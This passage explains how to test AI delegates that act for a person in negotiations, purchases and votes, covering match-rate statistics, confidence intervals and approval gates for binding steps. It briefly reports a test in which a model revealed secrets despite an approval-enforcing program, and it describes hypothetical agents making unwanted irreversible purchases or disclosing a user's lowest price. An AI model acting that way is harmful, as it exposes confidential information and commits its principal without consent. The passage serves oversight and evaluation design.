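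Those probabilities are least reliable in situations the test did not cover. The delegate should therefore always ask about an unfamiliar kind of trade or an unusually large sum, however confident it is. Software can enforce some of this. Liu tested a program, on only one model, that blocked binding steps without approval. It prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements but did not stop the model from revealing secrets.

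### How many choices the test needs

A match rate that sounds high for one decision can be low for a whole negotiation. Suppose a delegate matches her on 90 percent of moves, its errors are independent, and a negotiation takes eight moves:

chance of matching all eight = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

To have a 90 percent chance of matching all eight, it would have to match her on about 98.7 percent of individual moves.

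Real errors probably aren't independent. A delegate that misunderstands what she wants may get nearly every move wrong in some negotiations and none wrong in others. It would then match her on every move in more negotiations than the formula predicts, but the negotiations with errors would contain more of them. An early error can also lead to offers she would never have received, which makes the delegate's later moves hard to compare with hers.

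Requiring the simulation to match every move also holds it to a standard she might not meet herself. If she repeats each move 90 percent of the time, she has only a 43 percent chance of repeating all eight. The developer should therefore also check whether she would accept the final deal.

A short test leaves a lot of uncertainty even about single choices. If the delegate matches her on a share p of n independent choices, the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

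margin = 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

With 16 matches out of 20, the margin is about 18 percentage points, so the true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 98 percent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula usually understates the uncertainty in small tests. A delegate that got all 20 right would have a margin of zero, as if it could never make a mistake. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives these ranges:

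| Matches | Match rate in the test | Plausible true match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 200 of 250 | 80% | 75% to 84% |

Twenty choices are too few to certify a simulated person to act on someone's behalf. They provide even less information if they come from the same few negotiations, because the simulation tends to get moves within a negotiation right or wrong together. With five moves from each of four negotiations and a correlation of 0.5 between moves in the same negotiation, the 20 moves provide only about as much information as seven independent ones.

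Comparing her delegate with a generic agent is even harder, because only the choices on which they disagree can show which is better. If they disagree on a quarter of 20 choices, the developer has five useful comparisons. Even if the two were equally good, her delegate would beat the generic agent on at least four of the five about 19 percent of the time.

A trial with a thousand people could show that a method works on average without showing that it works for a particular user. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, both agents beat random guessing for 86 percent of participants, and at least one failed to do so for the other 14 percent. The trial average can still serve as a starting estimate for the user. Suppose the average match rate was 75 percent and the developer gives that result as much weight as 20 of her own choices. If the delegate then matches her on 16 of 20 choices, the combined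 estimate is 77.5 percent. Using the trial average this way is reasonable only if she resembles the people in the trial.

Few people would sit through 250 test offers. It may be more practical to have the delegate spend several months recording what it would do while the person it simulates makes the real decisions. She would have to decide before seeing its proposals, since otherwise she might go along with them.

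### When survey results may be enough

A delegate that suggests books or drafts replies to buyers does not need such a long test. If the woman sees each suggestion before it takes effect and can easily reject it, a simulation validated only on surveys may be good enough, because most of its mistakes would waste only a little of her time. The developer should still check that it is more useful than a generic assistant.

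Before an agent makes a binding decision, it needs to have passed the full test or to have that decision approved by the person it represents. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent could buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller never thought to rule out. Votes are also final, and an error shared by many delegates can change the result for everyone.

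Some tasks are harder to undo than they look. A delegate can return an unwanted pair of shoes, but only if the woman notices them in time. Small purchases add up, so she should limit total spending as well as the price of each purchase. A delegate that tells a buyer the woman's lowest price cannot take the message back, so permission to draft messages should not automatically include permission to send them.
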